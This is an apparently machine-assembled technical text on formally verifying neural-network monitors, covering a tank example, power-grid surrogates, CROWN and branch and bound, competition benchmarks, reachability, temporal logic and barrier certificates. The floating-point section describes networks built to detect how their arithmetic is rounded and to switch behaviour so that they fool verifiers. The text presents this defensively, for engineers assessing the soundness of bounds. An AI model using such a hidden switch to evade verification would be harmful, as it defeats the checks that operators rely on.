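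In July 2026 the department announced Stormbreaker, an extension for large language models and AI systems that act on their own. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes one of its methods, limit discovery, which makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. Engineers could do the same with the tank by raising the outflow in small steps until the monitor misses a demand. If the first miss comes at 2.7 m³ a minute, they have found the monitor's limit for one starting level and one water temperature. With a lower starting level, the monitor might fail at 2.3 m³ a minute.

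## Proving limits on a neural network's output

If engineers raise the tank's outflow in small steps until the monitor misses a demand, they learn only about the values they tried. The monitor could still fail between two values that it handled correctly. Formal verification closes such gaps by treating the trained network as a mathematical function and proving a bound on its output for a whole set of inputs at once. The bound requires no operational profile, because it holds for every input in the set, however often stress occurs.

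### The verification problem

Let $N(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$, and let $X$ be the set of inputs that the claim covers. The engineers want to show that $N(x)$ stays within limits for every $x$ in $X$. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, state this as an optimisation problem. They define a margin $f(x)$ that is negative whenever the output breaks a limit, and look for its smallest value:

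$$\gamma = \min_{x \in X} f(x)$$

If $\gamma$ is zero or more, the property holds everywhere in $X$. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample, like one from a falsification search. A complete verifier always determines whether the property holds, given enough computing time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

For the tank, $x$ contains the 240 readings of the last hour. Let $h$ be the latest level and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ the latest flows. If the flows stay as they are, the water balance puts the level ten minutes later at

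$$b(x) = h + \frac{10\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})}{20}$$

Only a forecast that is too high can prevent an alarm, so the engineers might try to prove that the forecast $N(x)$ is never more than 0.1 m above $b(x)$. The margin is then $f(x) = b(x) + 0.1 - N(x)$.

The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, most often the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU unit is either on, with output $z$, or off, with output 0. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function whose extreme values are easy to find. But a small network with three layers of fifty units has up to $2^{150}$ combinations, or about $10^{45}$, too many to check one at a time.

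### Encoding a ReLU unit exactly

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, rewrite the whole network as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The program represents its output $a$ with the help of a variable $r$ that can only be 0 or 1:

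$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,r, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-r)$$

When $r = 1$, the last constraint becomes $a \le z$. Combined with $a \ge z$, this gives $a = z$, so the unit is on. When $r = 0$, the third constraint becomes $a \le 0$, which forces $a = 0$, so the unit is off. The four constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

An optimisation program such as Gurobi can then search for the input with the smallest margin. If it finishes, it returns that input and its exact margin. The bounds $l$ and $u$ must hold for every input in $X$, and the search usually runs faster when they are closer to the true extremes.

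### Interval arithmetic and linear bounds

The quickest way to get $l$ and $u$ is interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. A tiny network shows its weakness:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never on at the same time. Interval arithmetic overestimates the maximum because it bounds each unit separately, even though both receive the same $x$.

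Splitting the range at zero tightens the bound. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second unit's output is 0 and the first unit's is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first unit's output is 0 and the second unit's is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so the verifier has proved the limit of 1 without testing individual values of $x$.

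A method called CROWN keeps track of shared inputs by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

CROWN carries these lines back through the layers until it has linear functions of the network's inputs that lie above and below the output. The extreme values of a linear function over a box of inputs are easy to calculate. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two cancels $x$ and gives a limit of 1 without splitting.

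### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always so exact. Consider a network whose output rises with $x$ and levels off at 0.5:

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

For an upper limit on $g$, CROWN needs the upper line of the first unit and the lower line of the second, which gives

$$g(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha\,(x - 0.5)$$

The best slope, $\alpha = 0.5$, gives a limit of 0.75, so a verifier that has to prove $g(x) \le 0.6$ returns "unknown", even though the property is true.

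Branch and bound then splits the problem in two, assuming that a chosen unit is on in one part and off in the other, and computes new bounds for each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until none are left or it finds a counterexample. In the example, it splits on the first unit. When that unit is off, $x$ is at most 0, so the second unit is off too and $g$ is 0. When the first unit is on, its output is exactly $x$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the limit becomes $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$, which completes the proof after one split.

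The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten the bounds and uses multipliers $\beta$ to include the assumptions about which units are on. The calculations run well on graphics processors, and the verifier can stop working on a part as soon as its bound is good enough.

For the tank, splitting on units is also more practical than splitting on readings. Halving the range of each of the 240 readings once would produce $2^{240}$ boxes. The network might have only 150 units, and many of those may never change state within the envelope.

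### Safe and unsafe grid states

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the exact encoding to networks that label the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe, a task similar to a monitor's. Their smallest grid had nine buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect. A state counted as safe if the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of six lines. The network had four inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and three layers of fifty ReLU units. It labelled 98.3% of test states correctly.

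They then calculated how far all four inputs could rise from zero before the network might stop answering "safe". For a version of the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the proof reached 32.7% of the range. The proof shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout that region, but not that the answer is correct. Repeated sampling of the grid model put the true safety limit at 31.7%, so some states near the edge of the proved region are unsafe even though the network provably calls them safe.

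The same problem arises in searches for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that produce a wrong label. If a 1% change turns "safe" into "unsafe", the network may be wrong, or the grid may have crossed its security limit. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis settled each case by running the conventional grid calculation on the changed input. When they added 1,152 confirmed adversarial examples from the training data and retrained the network, its accuracy on the test states rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

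The zero weights made verification much faster. With the grid's power balance included as a constraint, the proof above took 473 seconds for the dense network and about two seconds for the sparse one. For a grid with 162 buses and a network of 400 units, the solver had found no answer for the dense network after 50 minutes but needed 22 seconds for the sparse one. In both cases, the sparse network was only slightly less accurate.

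### Worst cases at the edge of the training data

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that output numbers rather than labels. An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without breaking the limits of generators and lines. The calculation takes time, so researchers train networks to imitate it. The paper used a simplified linear version for grids of 9 to 300 buses, in which each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

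On average, the worst violation over the whole set of loads was 6.7 times as large as the largest violation among 100,000 sampled cases. For the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 MW, while the worst case was 510.8 MW. Sampling 100,000 cases can miss violations of more than 500 MW because a grid with 99 independent loads has a vast number of load combinations. For the 57-bus grid, provably no combination of loads in the set would overload any line.

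To save time, Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut that weakens the claim that these worst cases are exact. They fixed the state of every unit that was always on or always off in 100,000 samples, which was more than half of the units. Such a unit could still switch for an unsampled combination, so the true worst case could be larger than the calculated one unless separate bounds confirm the unit's state over the whole set.

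The worst inputs lay at the boundary of the set. When the researchers kept the same networks but narrowed every load's range from 60–100% to 68–92%, all the worst cases they examined on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. They conclude that engineers should train a network on a wider range than they will use it on.

This matters because stressed states tend to lie near the edge of a plant's recorded data. To get the same benefit over the full 60–100% range, the engineers would have to train on roughly 52–108%. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% because the optimal power flow often has no solution there, so the extra training data may not exist. The tank's engineers, however, can train their network beyond its envelope on every side, because a simulator can calculate how the level changes at an outflow of 3.3 m³ a minute as easily as at 3.0.

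Specialised verifiers then made larger networks feasible. Chevalier and colleagues tested a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLU units for a 300-bus grid, with every load free to vary by 25% in either direction. They wanted to know whether any of 68 generators would exceed its limit. Instead of running 68 proofs, they added layers to the network that calculate the smallest margin, using the identity

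$$\min(x, y) = x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$$

With the generator limits at their normal values, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about six seconds. When the researchers raised the limits by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible. Gurobi had not finished the same proof after an hour.

### The 793-bus network

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues address the full, nonlinear version of the problem in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025, since revised). They use grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses and loads from 60% to 100% of nominal. For each grid, they drew 55,000 load patterns and used 5,000 of them as the test set.

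Two network designs differ in how much a verifier can check. A "power" network predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional solver then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. The verifier cannot analyze the solver's iterative calculations, so it can check only the network's own predictions. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the currents and power flows, so the verifier can check every operating limit.

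These formulas contain square roots and products, which need their own bounds. For training, Giraud and colleagues bounded each voltage magnitude above and below with simpler expressions that differ from it by at most about 8%, and bounded each product with linear functions. Such relaxations keep the resulting bound valid but make it looser.

In verification-informed training, the researchers add CROWN's upper bounds on the worst violations to the quantity that training minimises. This penalty acts on the whole set of loads, while an ordinary penalty acts only on the load patterns in the training data. The network first learns to imitate the solver for 50 rounds. The researchers then add penalties on voltages and currents, followed by penalties on generator power after round 300. This order helps because power is the product of voltage and current, so tight bounds on those two also tighten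 the bounds on power.

After training the network, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to calculate an upper bound on its violation. The verifier can only check whether the violation could exceed a given value, so they repeatedly halved an interval of possible bounds and tested the midpoint. If the verifier proved that the violation could not exceed the midpoint, the midpoint became the new upper limit. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they continued searching in the upper half. A timeout can therefore leave the final bound too high, but not too low.

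The table gives the largest voltage violation of each voltage network, in per unit, meaning as a fraction of the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Ordinary training: 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: verified bound | Verification-informed training: 5,000 tests | Verification-informed training: verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
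| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

For the network with ordinary training on the 793-bus grid, no test case broke a voltage limit by more than 0.01 per unit, but the verifier could only rule out violations above 53.0 per unit. The second figure is an upper bound rather than an observed error, and the true worst case lies between the two. The verifier had at most 300 seconds for each bound on this grid, and its relaxations of the nonlinear formulas are loose. Giraud and colleagues found that the bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even when they shrank the set of loads to a very small one, which they attribute to the relaxations.

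Verification-informed training narrowed the uncertainty to between 0.05 and 0.35. This greatly improves what the engineers can claim, but the upper figure is still far too high for a real grid, where voltages normally have to stay within several percent of nominal. Giraud and colleagues also say the bound may need to come down further before widespread use.

The improvement came with a rise in the largest violation in the tests, from 0.01 to 0.05. The network's match to active power demand at individual buses also fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and training took 28 hours instead of 20. Because the penalty averages over all components, a few can remain bad while most improve. In the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had bounds below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's was 10.8%.

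Some of the remaining gap may be real error, at least for currents and power. When a very low-impedance line connects two buses, a tiny difference in voltage drives a large current. Giraud and colleagues give an example in which a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50.

### Choosing a property for a monitor

When a network replaces a power flow solver, the voltage limits are fixed in advance, so a verifier can check whether a voltage is too high from the load and the network's output. Unlike this network, a monitor makes forecasts or raises alarms, but the same encoding, bounds and verification-informed training still apply because they depend only on the network's structure. The property being verified has to change, because whether a warning is correct depends on what the plant does next.

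Proving limits on a network's error is easier when equations define the correct output, as they do in optimal power flow. Venzke and colleagues put the conditions for the true optimum into the same optimization problem as the network, so the solver could search for the largest difference between the network's output and the optimum. In the 118-bus grid, a generator's predicted output could differ from the optimum by 266% of the generator's range, compared with 35% in the samples. This worked because the simplified power flow problem is linear, but the solver still could not finish within three hours for the 162- and 300-bus grids.

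The tank has a formula in the water balance, and the choice of bound needs care. Suppose the engineers have proved that the forecast is never more than 0.1 m above $b(x)$, and the alarm threshold is 2.0 m. The monitor is then certain to sound once $b(x)$ falls below 1.9 m. If the level drops steadily by $r$ metres a minute, that happens

$$10 - \frac{0.1}{r}$$

minutes before the water reaches 2.0 m. In a complete supply failure $r$ is 0.1, so the operators get at least nine minutes, less the wait for the next forecast. But if the supply only weakens from 2.0 to 1.8 m³ a minute, $r$ is 0.01 and the guaranteed lead time is zero. The same bound that is ample for a sudden failure is useless for a slow one. Raising the threshold to 2.1 m restores the full ten minutes at every speed, again less the wait for the next forecast, at the cost of more false alarms.

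The formula also assumes that the flows stay constant. If the outflow rises after the forecast, the level falls faster than $b(x)$ predicts and the alarm may come too late, even though the proof is correct. Accounting for changing flows and operator actions requires a different calculation that follows the level over time.

Even if a formula is good enough to judge the network, the plant may still need the network because it may detect patterns that the formula leaves out, such as a pump that is starting to weaken. The one-sided property allows for this because it lets the forecast be any distance below the formula's value, but never more than 0.1 m above it. The network can therefore add warnings, but it can cancel one only when the formula's value is within 0.1 m of the warning threshold.

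For most monitors, nobody can write down a formula for the correct output, such as the correct warning time for a worn bearing given its vibration and temperature. Engineers can still prove weaker properties, such as that lowering every level reading never raises the forecast, or that small gauge errors change it by only a few centimetres. These properties rule out some absurd behaviour, but a monitor can satisfy them and still miss every event that requires a warning, as one that always forecasts 3.0 m does.

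### Inputs outside the set

A load of 105% lies outside the set that Giraud and colleagues verified, so their bounds do not apply to it. This seriously limits the bounds' use under stress. During Winter Storm Elliott, demand exceeded one forecast by more than 10,000 MW, and a set of inputs based on expected demand can likewise be too small. The tank's envelope ends at an outflow of 3 m³ a minute. If the plant draws 3.15 m³ a minute to fight a fire, the proof no longer applies to the alarm, and a separate check has to detect that the readings have left the set.

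Engineers can enlarge the set of inputs before they start the proof, but this usually loosens the bounds and slows the calculation, and the network may actually behave worse in the added region. In a power grid, demand above 100% may also exceed what any generator schedule can meet. The correct answer is then a warning that operators must cut load, which a network that only outputs generator settings cannot give.

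A change in the physical system can invalidate the proof even when every input is in range. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout. If a storm takes out a line, the same generator settings produce different flows, so a bound on line overloads calculated for the intact grid no longer applies. Chevalier and colleagues include such outages by giving each line a variable that is 1 if the line is in service and 0 if it is out. The verifier then searches for the worst combination of loads and a single outage. On a small four-bus grid, an exact solver confirmed that the network was safe in all six cases, but the relaxed bounds proved it in only two. The other four would have needed further splitting.

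The shape of the input set also affects the bound. A box that lets each of the tank's readings vary freely includes impossible histories, such as a level that jumps by a metre in one minute. If the worst case is one of these, the bound is needlessly high. Adding a physical constraint removes the impossible histories. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this for the 162-bus grid by requiring generation to match demand. The region that the network provably classifies as unsafe then grew from 59.4% to 65.2% of the input range, close to the true 66.2%.

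But a physical constraint also removes sensor faults from the input set. If the tank's engineers require the level readings to agree with the flow readings, the set no longer includes histories in which the gauge sticks at 3.0 m while the tank drains. This tightens the bound, but it excludes one of the stress conditions the engineers care about most. A second proof can cover that fault. Its input set would contain histories with every level reading at 3.0 m, no inflow for the last four minutes and an outflow between 1.8 and 2.2 m³ a minute. The true level would then reach 2.0 m between nine and eleven minutes after the failure, so the network must forecast less than 2.0 m for every history in the set. Each further type of fault needs its own input set.

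### Network size and computing time

A proof takes more computation when the network has more units, more inputs or more strongly nonlinear formulas, so no single network size marks the limit of what can be proved. The annual verification competition gives an idea of current practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 separate tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition.

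| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Condition-based maintenance | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The maintenance benchmark is the closest to a predictive monitor, because its networks estimate a machine's remaining useful life. The time limit for its tasks averaged just under six minutes. A tank network with 240 inputs and three layers of fifty units would have about 17,000 parameters, so its size alone should not prevent a proof.

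The largest figure in the table does not necessarily mark the hardest proof, because difficulty also depends on the range of inputs covered. A task for an image network often involves checking only whether small changes to one picture can alter its label, a tiny set of inputs compared with the tank's whole envelope. A proof for a large network over a small set can be easier than one for a small network over a large set. A place on the list also does not mean that the tools can solve every task. They gain ten points for a right answer, lose 150 for a wrong one, and score nothing for a timeout or an "unknown".

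Not every tool in the competition produces a proof. One, SobolBox, samples the inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, a result its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Two others offer a statistical method for large networks alongside their exact ones. An engineer who reads "verified" in a supplier's report should ask which method produced the result.

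The 2026 competition also introduced a new version of the language engineers use to write properties. Unlike the previous version, it can handle several networks in one property. The tank's engineers need this after retraining, when they want to prove that the new network's forecast is never more than 2 cm above the old one's.

### Arithmetic in the deployed monitor

Proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, the result is 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

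*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proven limit can fail when the network runs on a real computer, whose arithmetic is inexact. Many verifiers are sound in theory, meaning that their limits enclose the output that exact arithmetic would produce, but those limits may not enclose the output of the computer at the plant. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them.

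These networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not mean that ordinary networks often break their bounds. In a small, normally trained network, rounding usually shifts the output only slightly. The tank's engineers could allow for this shift by proving a limit of 0.099 m instead of 0.1 m, provided they can show that rounding never adds more than 1 mm. That margin does not protect against a network in which someone has hidden a switch that rounding can trigger. An owner who buys a trained network from an outside supplier has to consider this possibility.

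Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so judges could in principle count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a counterexample overrides another tool's proof only if a fixed reference program reproduces the violation with no tolerance. They acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so cases very close to a limit still depend on the software that runs the network.

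Some tools account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, state that its results do so on ordinary processors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in proofs that limit how strongly a network reacts to small input changes. The engineers still have to verify the version that the plant will run. If a supplier compresses the tank network to 8-bit weights to fit it on a small controller, the weights change far more than they would from ordinary rounding, and the proof for the original network does not cover the compressed one.

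## Bounding the plant's behaviour over time

A verified bound on the network limits one forecast but does not bound how the water behaves afterwards. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that even formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. For a tank, the connection is the water balance, which network verifiers such as CROWN do not include. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), these verifiers are designed mainly for static checks and do not naturally handle continuous-time dynamics.

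### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis follows the plant forward from every state it might be in, under every disturbance the engineers allow. Let $\mathcal{X}_0$ be the set of starting states and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of allowed disturbances $d$. The reachable set at time $t$ contains every state the plant could then be in:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = \{x(t) : x(0) \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ d(s) \in \mathcal{D} \text{ for all } s \le t\}$$

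The plant is safe up to a given time if no reachable set up to that time contains an unsafe state. Engineers can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that provably contain the exact ones. If an over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set. If it contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach that state.

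The tank used so far is a poor example because its supply can stop completely. With the highest outflow and no inflow, its level could drop from 3.0 to 1.5 m in ten minutes, so its reachable set includes unsafe levels even on an ordinary day. A better example is a larger tank, also invented, with a more dependable supply. Its floor area is 50 m² and its level is 3.0 m. The outflow is at most 0.12 m³/s and the inflow is at least 0.05 m³/s.

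Over a step of $\Delta t$ seconds, the level changes as follows:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}) + e_k, \qquad |e_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The flows are the disturbance, and $e_k$ is the model error, which covers whatever the equation leaves out, such as a small leak. If $l_k$ is the lowest possible level at step $k$, the lowest possible level one step later is

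$$l_{k+1} = l_k + \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(q_{\text{in}}^{\min} - q_{\text{out}}^{\max}) - \varepsilon$$

With a step of 60 seconds and no model error, the lower end moves from 3.0 m to 3.0 + 60/50 × (0.05 − 0.12) = 2.916 m. The highest inflow and the lowest outflow give the upper end in the same way. After ten steps, the level is at least 2.16 m, above the 2.0 m limit, however the flows vary within their bounds.

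A model error of 0.01 m per step lowers the result to 2.06 m. An error of 0.02 m lowers it to 1.96 m, and the proof fails. A plant with several state variables needs a box or another shape instead of an interval, and the model error then enlarges the shape in every direction. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) does this for a system where a network replaces a slower controller. It computes a box for the system with the network, then adds a ball to cover the difference from the original system.

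### When the disturbance bound is false

Suppose the supply pump, under stress, delivers only 0.03 m³/s. The level after ten minutes could then be as low as 3.0 − 600 × 0.09/50 = 1.92 m, and the water could reach 2.0 m after about 9.25 minutes. The original calculation followed correctly from its disturbance bound, but the pump's reduced flow violates that bound.

The engineers can also solve the same calculation for the inflow. The level stays at or above 2.0 m for ten minutes as long as the inflow is at least 0.12 − 50/600, or about 0.037 m³/s. The owner then knows how far the inflow can fall below the assumed 0.05 m³/s before the conclusion fails, and a flow meter on the supply line can show when it drops below that minimum.

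Testing the pump with worn blades, a clogged filter or low supply voltage gives a better disturbance bound than taking the lowest inflow from the plant's records, because those records cover little operation under stress.

### Adding the water balance to a verified forecast

Reachability also closes a gap in the proof for the original 20 m² tank. That proof limited the forecast to 0.1 m above $b(x)$, the level ten minutes ahead if the flows stay constant. If the net outflow can rise by up to 0.2 m³ a minute after a forecast, the tank can lose up to 2 m³ more water over those ten minutes than it would at constant flows, which lowers the level by up to another 0.1 m.

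Suppose the alarm threshold is 2.2 m. If the monitor raises no alarm, its forecast is at least 2.2 m, so $b(x)$ is at least 2.1 m and the true level ten minutes later is at least 2.0 m. The absence of an alarm therefore rules out a crossing in the next ten minutes.

A complete supply failure changes the flow by 2 m³ a minute, ten times the allowance, so the absence of an alarm just before the failure does not show that the water will stay above 2.0 m. The next forecast, at most a minute later, accounts for the lost inflow, and the monitor must then raise the alarm. If the pump draws its usual 2 m³ a minute, the alarm comes at least nine minutes before the water falls to 2.0 m.

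### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for properties that involve both measured values and time. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) attributes it to Maler and Nickovic. In this notation, the claim about the larger tank is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,600]}\,(h \ge 2.0)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and the brackets give the period in seconds. The formula also has a robustness value, here the smallest value of $h(t) - 2.0$ during the ten minutes. It is 0.16 m in the original worst case and −0.08 m with the stressed pump. The sign tells whether the property holds, and the size tells by how much.

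Fainekos and Pappas prove, for a closely related logic, that if a signal satisfies a property with robustness $\varepsilon$, every signal that stays within $\varepsilon$ of it also satisfies the property. If a simulated level has a robustness of 0.16 m, the real level therefore satisfies the property too, as long as the model error stays below 0.16 m throughout. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is a standard reference for robustness values in signal temporal logic.

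The monitor's own safety property needs an operator that looks back. With time in minutes, $N$ as the forecast and an alarm threshold of 2.0 m, it reads

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(h \ge 2.0 \;\lor\; \mathbf{O}_{[5,10]}\,(N < 2.0)\big)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", and $\mathbf{O}_{[5,10]}$ means "at some time between ten and five minutes ago". To get the robustness value, one replaces "always" with a minimum, and "or" and "at some time" with maxima:

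$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\Big(h(t) - 2.0,\; \max_{t-10 \le s \le t-5}\,(2.0 - N(s))\Big)$$

At the moment the water crosses 2.0 m, the inner maximum equals the negative of the score used in the search for rare failures. A search program can therefore take its score directly from the written property, so engineers do not have to invent one for each monitor.

A property can hold with a large $\rho$ and still have little margin in time. If the forecast drops from 2.4 to 1.5 m five minutes and ten seconds before the crossing, it passes the alarm threshold by half a metre, but the alarm is only ten seconds from being late. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* deals with this time margin, which is how far events can shift before the property fails. Both margins are worth reporting because the operators need five minutes' warning.

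### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function $B$ of the plant's state that separates all possible trajectories from the unsafe region. For a plant that changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x,d)$, the function must meet three conditions:

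$$B(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every starting state}$$

$$B(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state}$$

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\,f(x,d) \le 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } d \text{, wherever } B(x) = 0$$

The plant starts where $B$ is zero or less, and by the last condition $B$ cannot rise above zero. Since $B$ is positive in every unsafe state, the plant never reaches one.

Suppose the larger tank has a reserve pump that runs whenever the level is at or below 2.3 m and adds at least 0.07 m³/s. The engineers can try $B = 2.3 - h$. $B$ is −0.7 at the starting level of 3.0 m and above 0.3 at unsafe levels, which are those below 2.0 m. At 2.3 m the inflow is at least 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12 m³/s, which matches the highest outflow, so the level cannot fall below 2.3 m. These checks prove safety for all time, whereas the reachable set covered only ten minutes.

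With the stressed pump, the inflow at 2.3 m is only 0.10 m³/s, so the last condition fails. A barrier certificate therefore depends on the disturbance bound as much as a reachable set does.

$B$ is harder to find for a more complicated plant. If polynomials describe the plant, a computer can search for a polynomial $B$ by writing the conditions as sums of squares, which are never negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie make this search easier by requiring the last condition at every state rather than only where $B = 0$. This stricter version excludes some valid certificates, including the one above, which fails because the tank's level may fall at 2.8 m.

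Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, show that under certain technical conditions every safe system has a certificate. But a failed search is not evidence that a system is unsafe, since the program may have searched only polynomials of too low a degree. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as $B$, an approach that *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) develops further. They must then verify that the network satisfies the conditions over the whole set of states. For plants with random disturbances, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* gives a version of the certificate that bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

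### Learned models of the plant

A worn compressor may not have a simple equation like a tank's. Engineers can instead train a network to predict the plant's next state and use it in the reachability calculation. The model's error bound $\varepsilon$ then has to hold everywhere in the envelope, because a larger error at a single state could take the real plant outside the computed set.

Finite data can establish such a bound only under a further assumption. The usual one is smoothness, in the form of a Lipschitz constant $L$ that limits how fast the error can change. If every point of the envelope lies within a distance $r$ of a tested point $x_i$, then

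$$|e(x)| \le \max_i |e(x_i)| + L\,r$$

Suppose a learned tank model has three inputs (level, inflow and outflow), each scaled from 0 to 1 across the envelope. The engineers divide each range into ten parts and test the centre of all 1,000 cells, so no input is more than 0.05 from a tested value. If the error is at most 0.005 m at the tested points and $L$ is 0.1 m, the error is at most 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 m everywhere, which is small enough for the ten-minute proof to hold.

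The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, calculate that dividing each of ten inputs into ten parts requires ten billion tests.

Engineers also need a value for the constant $L$. They can calculate how steep the network is from its weights, but how sharply the plant responds depends on its physics. The steepest change in the data is only a lower limit for $L$, because the plant may respond more sharply between the recorded points. If a relief line opens at 2.5 m, the outflow jumps at that level and no finite $L$ exists. Many stress conditions, such as a pump trip or a burst pipe, involve a similar jump.

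When the equations are known, the smoothness assumption is easier to justify. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) studies railway power supplies. It derives Lipschitz constants for the equations and the network, checks a stability condition on a finite mesh, and extends the result to the points in between. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver to search the continuous region for any point where a learned reachability function is too inaccurate. Its example uses a two-variable system and a network with 16 neurons. The solver limits how large a network the method can handle.

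When the equations are unknown, engineers can make the model agree with measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on pressure data from a hydraulic unit. The network's prediction errors made the verification results untrustworthy, so the paper added bounded uncertainties to it until the reachable sets enclosed every measured trajectory. These sets were wider than those from a physics-based model. Enclosing every recorded trajectory is a sensible minimum requirement, but it does not limit the error in unrecorded transients. Statistical methods, including *PCA-DDReach* (2025), instead put margins around predicted trajectories, and these margins hold with a stated probability.

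### Longer horizons and switching equipment

Model error accumulates over time. If an error in the state grows by a factor $L_s$ in each step and the model adds up to $\varepsilon$, the total after $n$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L_s + L_s^2 + \dots + L_s^{\,n-1})$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 m, the factor makes an enormous difference:

| Growth factor per step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
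|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
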